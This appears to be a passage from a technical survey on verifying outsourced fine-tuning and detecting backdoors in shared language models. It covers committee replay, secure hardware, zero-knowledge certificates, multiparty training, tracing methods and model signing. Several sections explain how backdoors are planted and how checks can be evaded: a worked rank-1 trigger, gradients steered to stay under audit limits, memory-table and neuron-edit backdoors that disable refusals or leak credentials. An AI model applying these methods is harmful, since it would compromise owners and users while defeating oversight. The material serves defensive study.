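Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, give the checking to a committee and assume that most of its members are honest. The procedure has five steps:

1. The owner publishes the starting model, the dataset, the training rules, the random seeds that fix the order of the data, and a limit on how much an honest replay may differ.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. It then posts hashes on a blockchain that commit it to the saved states and the final model.
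3. A public random draw selects the intervals to audit.
4. Each committee member loads the state from the start of a selected interval, repeats the training, and compares the result with the state the provider saved at the end.
5. If the committee accepts every selected interval, the provider gets its payment. If any interval fails, the provider loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

The seeds matter because, as Jia and colleagues note, an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean training examples.

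In step 4, the committee compares gradients instead of weights. It computes the gradient at the provider's final state and at its own, using the same batch of data, and takes the difference for each trainable weight. It then checks these differences, percentile by percentile, against the published limit, because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few weights. To set the limit, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten kinds of graphics chip, recorded the largest differences, and tripled them.

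#### Detection and false alarms

The researchers first tested four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals and checked all 1,000. The method detected every tampered interval and raised no false alarms.

They then tried an attacker who knows the limit. At each step, it adds a push towards a chosen wrong answer to the honest gradient:

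$$g = g_{\text{honest}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{target}}$$

The attacker makes $\lambda$ as large as it can without failing the check. The targets were 100 cases in which the model narrowly preferred the right answer, so they were easy to change. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86% of them when nobody checked the training and none when it had to stay within OVIG's limit. An accuracy test would have been a poor substitute, because in a longer run on an image network without this check, the attacker changed all ten of its targets while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

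When the attacker had to pass a version of RTTD instead, the attack changed 64% of the targets. This result raises concern about RTTD but is not a fair test of it, because Su and colleagues adapted the method to a language model. Jia and colleagues say their preferred distance works only for classifiers and that text-generating models would need a new one. The attack also altered particular answers rather than planting a trigger.

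OVIG's perfect scores apply only to the intervals the committee opens. If the committee audits 5% of intervals and the provider tampers with one, the tampering goes undetected 95% of the time.

False alarms could be a greater problem for an owner who cannot see the contributor's data. Su and colleagues set the limit using a dataset of mathematics problems and then audited honest training on general instructions. The check rejected 1.1% of honest intervals. If errors are independent, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly fail an honest provider about 24% of the time ($1 - 0.989^{25} \approx 0.24$). There were no false alarms when the two datasets were swapped. An owner who sets the limit on its own cases cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

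#### Cost and deposits

Su and colleagues estimate that verification adds 14.3% to the computation when five committee members audit 5% of the training. If each member repeats 5% of the steps, the five together repeat the equivalent of a quarter of the run, so an owner might plan for more than 14.3%. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the stored evidence by a factor of nearly 2,000, to about 46 gigabytes in their example.

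Because small audits miss most one-off tampering, the method relies on the deposit to deter it. Let $p$ be the chance that the audit catches a dishonest provider and $\eta$ the chance that it wrongly fails an honest one. The penalty $L$ must satisfy

$$L > \frac{S + (1-p)\,V}{p-\eta} - R$$

where $S$ is what the provider saves by cheating, $V$ is the value of a successful attack to it, and $R$ is its payment. In the paper's example with 5% audits, a deposit of about $493 is enough.

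That amount could deter a company from skipping work to save money. But suppose a working backdoor is worth $100,000 to the provider, with $p = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.005$. The term containing $V$ is then $0.95 \times 100{,}000 / 0.045$, or about $2.1 million, by itself. Few contributors would put up such a deposit, and the owner would have to guess $V$ to set it. Auditing more intervals is a better defense against deliberate sabotage than raising the deposit.

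### Auditable fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for clients who fine-tune a provider's private model and never receive its weights. The client supplies the data, and the provider has to show, without revealing the model, that it used the data as agreed.

The system relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. The environment can also prove to an outsider which program it is running. Large models do not fit inside one, so Jin and colleagues divide the training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps.

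While training on ordinary hardware, the provider stores each block's inputs and outputs, along with the weights at the start and end, and sends hashes of all these records to the client. After training, the client chooses blocks to check. The protected processor loads each chosen block, confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results agree. Neighbouring blocks share the records at their common edge, so the provider cannot pass one set of numbers out of a block and a different set into the next.

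For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this made training 18% to 36% slower, depending on the size of the blocks. The provider had to store 131 to 201 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. Running all of the training in protected hardware would be far slower, since even a much smaller image network took 31 times as long to train that way.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of tampering:

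| What the provider does | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The calculation assumes that the check detects every tampered block it opens. Separate tests support this assumption for changes to the weights, because the changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences.

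A client who suspects that the provider swapped the data is best off checking the input blocks, where the data enter the model. Jin and colleagues give the example of P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues' persistent backdoor, which required 1,401 poisoned examples. These would affect at least 22 input blocks, so checking a tenth of them all would catch the attack about 90% of the time. Tampering with the weights is harder to catch because it may affect only one block. If it does, the client has to check half of all the blocks in the model for an even chance of finding it.

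### Certificates that limit the change

A contributor can also prove something about the finished weights without anyone repeating the training. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose certificates that limit the difference $\Delta$ between a layer's original and returned weights. The contributor can prove that the difference has

- a limited norm, $\|\Delta\|_F \le \epsilon$, so the overall size of the change is small;
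- a limited rank, $\text{rank}(\Delta) \le r$, as in a LoRA adapter;
- limited sparsity, so at most $k$ individual weights changed.

The owner commits to the original weights, and the contributor commits to the returned ones. The contributor then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, to prove a limit on the rank of the difference between the two sets of weights, the contributor encodes both sets and the low-rank difference as polynomials. The verifier checks that the values agree at a random point. If the true rank is above the limit, the probability that they agree is less than $2^{-243}$ for a layer of up to 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

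The verifier never sees the training data. For the small language model GPT-2, the contributor took about six minutes to produce a 1.7-megabyte proof, which the verifier checked in about 10 milliseconds. These times are provisional because the prototype simulates one of the main cryptographic components.

In 500 trials each, the system rejected every rank-16 change presented as rank 8 and every change to 500 weights presented as a change to 100. It also rejected 498 of 500 changes that exceeded the norm limit by 50%, but this result is doubtful. The test measures the change in 40 random directions and rejects it if any measurement exceeds a threshold. With the threshold the paper gives, the test should catch such a change only about one time in eight.

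An owner who receives the full weights can calculate the norm, rank and number of changes directly, so they don't need a proof. The certificates are more useful to a regulator or later user who has to trust a model without seeing its weights.

#### Why a rank-8 adapter can contain a backdoor

A matrix of rank 8 is a sum of eight matrices of the form $a\,b^\top$. Each adds $a$ to the output in proportion to how strongly the input contains the pattern $b$. One such matrix is enough for a backdoor if $b$ matches the trigger.

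Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and the second is 0 for ordinary images and 1 when the trigger is present. A contributor adds the rank-1 change

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the ordinary input $(3, 0)$, the change adds nothing to the output. For $(3, 1)$, it adds 5 to the first output number, which could be the score of the attacker's chosen answer. The contributor has seven parts left for the honest task, and the total rank is at most 8.

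A limit on rank does not restrict which patterns the adapter responds to, although real networks rarely separate a trigger from ordinary inputs so neatly. Limits on norm and sparsity leave similar gaps, since a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights or changes to only a few of them. Shang and colleagues state that their certificates do not guarantee benign behaviour, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

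### When the contributor cannot reveal its data

Certificates are the only method that avoids repeating the training, but they prove the least about how the model was trained. Repeating the training requires the training data, which a hospital or other contributor often cannot reveal.

| Method | Fixed before the check | Who sees the training data | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated training (RTTD) | Data, settings and starting weights | Every provider | The primary's model behaves like the others after the repeated sub-runs |
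| Committee replay (OVIG) | Data, settings and saved states | The provider and the committee | The audited intervals match the declared training, within a tolerance |
| Auditable fine-tuning (AFTUNE) | Data, settings and records of each block | The client and the provider | The audited blocks match the declared training, within a tolerance |
| Integrity certificates | Original and returned weights | The contributor only | The change stays within the agreed limit |

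Su and colleagues acknowledge that OVIG offers no data privacy during an audit. If the law allows it, an auditor could repeat the training on the contributor's premises. Otherwise, the parties need a way for the auditor to check the training without seeing the data.

#### Secure hardware

AFTUNE's design could work in the opposite direction. A contributor would keep its data and send the owner hashes of the dataset and of its training records. Protected hardware on the contributor's site would then rerun the blocks the owner selects and report only whether they passed. The owner would learn that the contributor trained on the dataset it committed to, but not what the dataset contains. Jin and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

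Protected hardware would require the owner to trust a processor in the contributor's building. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware itself, so their guarantees fail if such an attack succeeds. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in protected hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through the host machine and the processor's inner workings. The hardware would make cheating considerably harder for an ordinary hospital, but less so for an attacker with specialist skills and unlimited time with the machine.

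#### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, the contributor could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that running the agreed code on a dataset it has committed to produces the returned weights. Nobody else would have to see the data or trust a processor.

The obstacle to proving how a model was trained is the computation required. Jin and colleagues report that one system added as much as 15 minutes to the generation of a single token by a language model with 13 billion weights, and training takes much more computation than generating a token. They also mention a system that can prove fine-tuning, but only for LoRA adapters, in which few weights change. Such proofs may become practical first for contributors who return adapters.

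#### Secure multiparty computation

Several organisations can also train a model together without revealing their data. In secure multiparty computation, each data owner splits every number into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. For example, 7 might be split into 52 and −45, which add up to 7. Neither share alone reveals the original number, but the servers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by working on their shares and exchanging messages. After training, they can combine their shares to recover the model's weights.

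This replaces the handover. The contributor supplies data but does not receive the weights or run the training, so it lacks the access that model poisoning requires, but the owner now has to trust the servers.

Many of these systems are only passively secure, meaning their guarantees hold only if every server follows the rules. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can cheat with almost no risk of detection. This weakens one defense of the assumption, that cheating would visibly damage the model and ruin the cheater's reputation.

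In most passively secure systems, a dishonest server can add an error of its choice whenever the servers multiply two hidden numbers, without knowing either number. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, whose label is 1. Training uses the difference, $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, and because it is negative, the model becomes more confident in that answer. If a server adds 0.9 to the hidden probability, the difference becomes 0.8, and the model becomes less confident instead. The honest servers don't notice the change because they see only random-looking shares.

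Jagielski and colleagues combine such errors to shift, cancel or enlarge the model's updates, which lets a server poison the model or make it leak other parties' training data. They simulated the attacks on ordinary training instead of running them in a working multiparty system, and they argue that this makes little difference to the results.

Actively secure systems are built to withstand servers that deviate from the protocol, but they need more computation and communication than passively secure ones. An owner who uses multiparty training to guard against tampering needs an actively secure system, because a passively secure one assumes that every server follows the protocol.

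Checking that the contributor carried out the agreed training is easiest when the owner supplied the data. When the contributor's data must stay private, checking currently requires secure hardware, computationally intensive cryptography, or an auditor whom both sides trust.

### Correct training on poisoned data

None of these methods stops a contributor from poisoning its data and then training correctly on it. Committing to the dataset early prevents later changes but does not show that the data was clean.

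Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace* that multiparty systems can force participants to follow the protocol and still be open to data poisoning, while the secrecy of the data rules out the usual ways of cleaning it. A committee that sees the data can at least filter it with activation clustering or a similar method, but an owner who receives only a pass result from secure hardware cannot.

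Verification still helps, because a contributor that must run the agreed code is left with only the attacks that work through the data.

### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Some poisoned models will pass every check, so the owner also needs a way to investigate after something goes wrong. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for models that several data owners train together by multiparty computation. UTrace starts from a single wrong answer that someone has noticed while using the model.

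When a model gives a wrong answer, UTrace calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then compares this direction with the direction in which each training example pushed the weights. An example that pushed them the same way may have helped cause the error. UTrace combines the scores of each data owner's most relevant examples and ranks the owners by responsibility. It uses only the most relevant examples because averaging over all of them would hide an attacker who poisoned only a few.

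An older approach removes one data owner's influence from the model and checks whether the error disappears. It can fail when two owners supply the same poison, because removing either one leaves the other's contribution in place. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on image, text and malware data and report that it also works when several owners share the poisoning.

UTrace needs records from the training, which it compresses so that the data owners do not have to be available later. In a serial workflow, these records may not exist, and a contributor who kept them could falsify them.

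A serial workflow offers a simpler method if the owner has a checkpoint from every handover and knows the trigger. The owner adds the trigger to a set of test images and measures the attack success rate of each version. Suppose five hospitals trained the model in turn:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Sent out by the owner | 0.4% |
| After hospital A | 0.5% |
| After hospital B | 0.3% |
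| After hospital C | 96% |
| After hospital D | 71% |
| After hospital E | 83% |

The behaviour first appeared during hospital C's turn. The test needs no training data and takes a few minutes for an ordinary image network. The owner should test every version instead of using binary search, because a backdoor can weaken and then recover, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

For the evidence to be reliable, each hospital should send the owner a copy of the version it passes on, and the next hospital should confirm the hash of the file it received. Without that confirmation, hospital C could send the owner a clean copy and pass a tampered one to hospital D, which would then be blamed.

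The result shows when the behaviour appeared, which may not be when someone planted it. A dormant backdoor from hospital A could become active when hospital C fine-tunes the model honestly or when the owner adds a category. Hospital C may also have trained honestly on images that somebody else poisoned. If the parties agreed to keep their data and training records, an auditor can repeat the training from the version hospital C received. If the backdoor appears again, the cause lies in the data or the earlier weights. If it doesn't, hospital C did something other than the training it declared.

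## Tampering and trust in public model repositories

An owner that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no agreement with the people who train them further. Those people have not promised to keep checkpoints or declare their data, so the owner usually cannot replay their training. The owner has the uploaded file, the uploader's account name, and its own original weights.

### How outside changes reach the owner

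On Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, users can propose changes to someone else's repository, which the owner can accept or reject. A proposal might correct a line of documentation or replace the weights. An owner can review a change to a program line by line, but can't judge new weights by reading several billion numbers. Some repositories also include the Python code that defines the network, and an attacker who alters that code can interfere with the owner's next fine-tuning run without touching the weights.

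An attacker could also tamper with a model through a format-conversion service, which loads the model and writes a copy in a different file format. The owner may then add that copy to its repository. Conversion changes the file's checksum even when every weight stays the same, so the owner has to load both files and compare the weights. If the service also compresses the model by rounding its weights, small differences will appear throughout, and the owner would do better to run its own conversion and compare the two results.

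An owner can also merge its model with someone else's version, usually by taking a weighted average:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,W_{\text{owner}} + a\,W_{\text{other}}$$

Here $a$ is the share given to the other version. In the earlier example, a rank-1 change adds 5 to the score of the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. An equal merge ($a = 0.5$) reduces this to 2.5, which is still enough for that answer to win if it trailed by less than 2.5. A contributor who expects an equal merge can start with an addition of 10 so that 5 remains, just as an attacker in model replacement enlarges its update to offset the averaging.

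Adapters are easier to examine when they are separate from the model, but anyone can add an adapter to the full weights and publish only the sum. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an experiment of this kind with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Someone who downloads the result sees an ordinary set of weights. The developer of the original model could subtract the original weights to recover the adapter, apart from rounding errors.

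Finally, the owner may adopt a popular derivative that different people have fine-tuned, merged with another model and compressed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this kind of inheritance to a compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984. The compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into every program it compiled, including later versions of itself, so reading the source code revealed nothing. A model passes on a backdoor less reliably, since further training may weaken it, but the owner has the same difficulty tracing the behaviour to its source. A high download count offers little assurance, because it doesn't show how many people looked for a trigger. Semgrep also warns that developers can easily fine-tune a model to pass benchmarks.

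Two earlier designs tried to make such contributions more orderly. In ColD Fusion (2022), contributors download the current model, fine-tune it on their own tasks and send it back, and the repository averages the returned versions to make the next one. As in federated averaging, this limits a single contributor's influence, but a contributor can overcome the limit by enlarging their update. Git-Theta (2023) extends the version-control system Git to track changes to individual groups of weights, so a maintainer can see which contribution changed which group and undo it. This would give an owner the history that serial handovers often lack, but it would not show whether a recorded change is harmful.

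### The 2026 demonstrations

Planting a backdoor in an open model takes little time or money. Digital Trends reports an experiment from July 2026 by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then trained it to write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

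Digital Trends doesn't name the model, give a success rate, or make clear whether the insecure code appeared only after a trigger. If it appeared in response to ordinary requests, an owner could find the problem by checking a sample of the code the model generates.

The security company ProjectDiscovery did use a trigger when it hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The researchers then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line tool for coding agents (programs that write code and run commands for a user). When the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. The harm depended on the access the user had given the agent as well as on the weights. Unlike a backdoored image classifier, which can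 only give a wrong answer, a backdoored agent can act on the owner's systems while the owner is still testing it. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), likewise discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine.

Other demonstrations used adapters. Origin, a security company, used about 200 artificial examples to train an adapter for a model with half a billion weights. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the rest paired a compound code, an assay value or the word "confidential" with the hidden behaviour. These triggers would turn up naturally in a drug company's work, so the attacker would not have to insert anything into the user's input. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used LoRA to plant a backdoor in five open models with different designs. The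 backdoor responded to the codebase the model was working on, and the models otherwise behaved normally.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports tests on a few hundred deliberately backdoored models. It argues that cheap fine-tunes like these are unrealistic and that a model attacked so naively is unlikely to reach production. This objection is fair for a large developer that tests a model widely and trains it further before release, but weaker for a small team that adopts a stranger's adapter because it scores well on the team's task. The demonstrations show that almost anyone can afford to make a backdoored contribution, but they don't test whether an owner would accept it.

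#### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can also edit the weights without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one such technique, called Lazarus. Researchers at Microsoft rewrote fewer than ten rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output an attacker's command. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor during a routine task, and the agent could then download and run the attacker's code.

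An owner is unusually well placed to catch this because they have the original weights, which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says are required for reliable detection. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few weight vectors (the lists of weights that belong to individual neurons). Suppose fine-tuning moves a typical neuron's vector by a distance of 0.02 and the edit moves ten of them by 1.5. If the owner sorts the neurons by how far their vectors moved, those ten come first.

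A contributor who expects this comparison could adapt to it, as in Khilar's experiments, by spreading the backdoor over more neurons or planting it by fine-tuning. Papailiopoulos himself warns that no scan can prove a model safe.

#### BadEngram

A comparison also has to cover the whole model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a backdoor in a part that an owner might mistake for passive storage. Some newer language models keep large tables of learned values. For each short sequence of words in the input, the model looks up a row of numbers $e$ and adds a processed version of it to its internal state $h$. Leaving out a smoothing step, the calculation is

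$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,W_o\,e \qquad \text{with} \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{h}\cdot\overline{W_k\,e}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$W_o$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, the bars mean that the model first rescales both vectors to a standard size, and $d$ is the length of $h$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ acts as a gate that controls how much of the retrieved information gets in. Because the same words always retrieve the same row, an attacker can choose an unusual trigger phrase and adjust the matrices so that the rows it retrieves push the model towards a chosen answer. This leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

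Fogel and colleagues first tried this on a small model that picks one of five tools. When they changed the matrices and the 72 table rows that the trigger retrieves, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 99.6%. When they restored the original retrieved values but left the trigger in the input, attack success fell to 0.15%, which shows that the backdoor worked through the memory. They could also plant a backdoor without changing the table, with a success rate of 90.3%.

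They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. They changed 32.8 million of them (0.019%), all in the part that processes the retrieved values. The trigger was meant to switch off the model's refusals. The table shows how often the model gave real help with harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers trained a separate tampered version for each collection and tested it on requests they had left out of training.

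| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Tampered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Tampered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the tampered model was slightly safer on HarmBench than the original, so it would have done better in a safety test. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the version trained for AdvBench answered 84 correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

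The attack failed on roughly half of the triggered HarmBench requests, and Fogel and colleagues established the mechanism only in the small model. They also assume that the recipient loads the modified file without checking it. The developer of the original model could subtract the original weights from the modified ones and see exactly which had changed. But if the developer had asked the contributor to add new knowledge through the memory, it would expect changes there.

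### Break-ins, malicious files and poisoned weights

These demonstrations show what an attacker could do. Evidence of what attackers have done in public repositories mostly concerns accounts, services and program code.

In July 2026 an intruder using autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the intruder was OpenAI, which had been testing an unreleased model on a hacking benchmark. An intruder who controls such a service might be able to replace a popular model's files or approve a proposed change in the owner's name. The break-in shows that owners can't assume the host is secure, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a model's weights.

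Malicious code in model files is better documented. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Loading a pickle file can run any command an attacker has added to those instructions. The security company Rapid7 describes attackers using pickle files in open-source models to deliver software that remotely controls a victim's computer. An owner who loads a returned pickle file may lose control of the machine before testing the model. The owner can avoid this by accepting only formats that store numbers and no instructions.

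JFrog's figure doesn't measure how many models have poisoned weights, because a scanner can recognise suspicious commands in a file, but a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers. Researchers made PoisonGPT, a well-known model with deliberately edited weights, as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence of a real attack either.

Semgrep wrote on 10 July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. None of the incidents above involves an owner who took back a poisoned version of its own model.

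This absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a working backdoor gives nobody a reason to investigate. Suppose that 20 owners have adopted poisoned models, and that each case has a 5% chance of somebody discovering and publishing it. The chance of seeing no reports at all is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If each case had an even chance of coming to light, the chance that none would is about one in a million. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against attacks that are easy to notice, such as sabotage that visibly ruins a model, but only slight evidence against hidden ones. An owner that discovers it has distributed a backdoored model may also prefer to withdraw it quietly.

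### How model signing works

An owner can at least make sure that nobody swaps the file on its way from the contributor. A checksum stored in the same repository as the model is not enough, because an intruder who replaces the model can replace the checksum too. A digital signature solves this with a private key, which the contributor keeps secret, and a public key, which the contributor gives out.

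1. The contributor computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and any code, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It computes a hash of the manifest and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature.
3. It sends the files, the manifest and the signature to the owner.
4. The owner uses the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest. It then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list.

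A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how the keys work together. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key 7. If the manifest's hash is 5, the contributor's signature is the remainder when $5^7$ is divided by 33:

$$5^7 = 78{,}125 = 2{,}367 \times 33 + 14$$

The signature is 14. The owner raises it to the power 3 and again takes the remainder:

$$14^3 = 2{,}744 = 83 \times 33 + 5$$

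This gives back 5, the hash of the manifest, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed a file and updated the manifest, the manifest's hash might be 6, which wouldn't match 5. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, but real keys have hundreds of digits.

The owner has to get the public key through a channel that an attacker at the repository can't alter, such as a direct exchange between the two organisations. The contributor should keep the private key away from its repository account, so that someone who steals the account still can't sign. Because old signatures stay valid, an attacker could substitute an earlier model that the contributor signed, so the manifest should state which version the contributor started from.

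With these precautions, the owner can reasonably assume that the file received is the file sent. Fogel and colleagues tested a program that checks a model against a signed manifest before loading it. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the version with the altered memory. They note that the program cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

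flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that signing removed much of the danger from malicious derivatives years ago. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so anyone who insists on the original release never loads it. That is correct for people who only want the original. An owner who wants to benefit from someone else's training has to accept a new hash, and the signature then shows who is responsible for the file. In an open repository even that may mean little. If the contributor is an anonymous account, the owner learns only that the same key signed this file and the earlier ones.

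### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on open-weight models, summarised by Help Net Security, advises organisations to start with signatures and establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". If a model is unsigned, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. The companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting task performance. An owner should therefore repeat safety tests on a returned model, even if the contributor was honest and accuracy has not changed.

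Help Net Security describes the guidance as advice for enterprises that run open-weight models, and mentions no procedure for a developer who takes contributions back. Most of the advice still applies, since that developer also receives a model that others have modified. But checking that a file matches the published original doesn't help when the file is supposed to be different. The developer also needs a signature from the contributor and a comparison with its own original. Microsoft's advice on Lazarus is closer to this situation, because Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

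Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that checks before deployment cannot remove all the risk, so they also recommend controls outside the model, such as filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access, and having people oversee it. For agents, Microsoft also recommends granting only the permissions a task needs, running generated code in isolation, restricting network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These measures don't depend on finding the backdoor. If ProjectDiscovery's model had run without access to the project's credentials, triggering the backdoor could not have exposed them.
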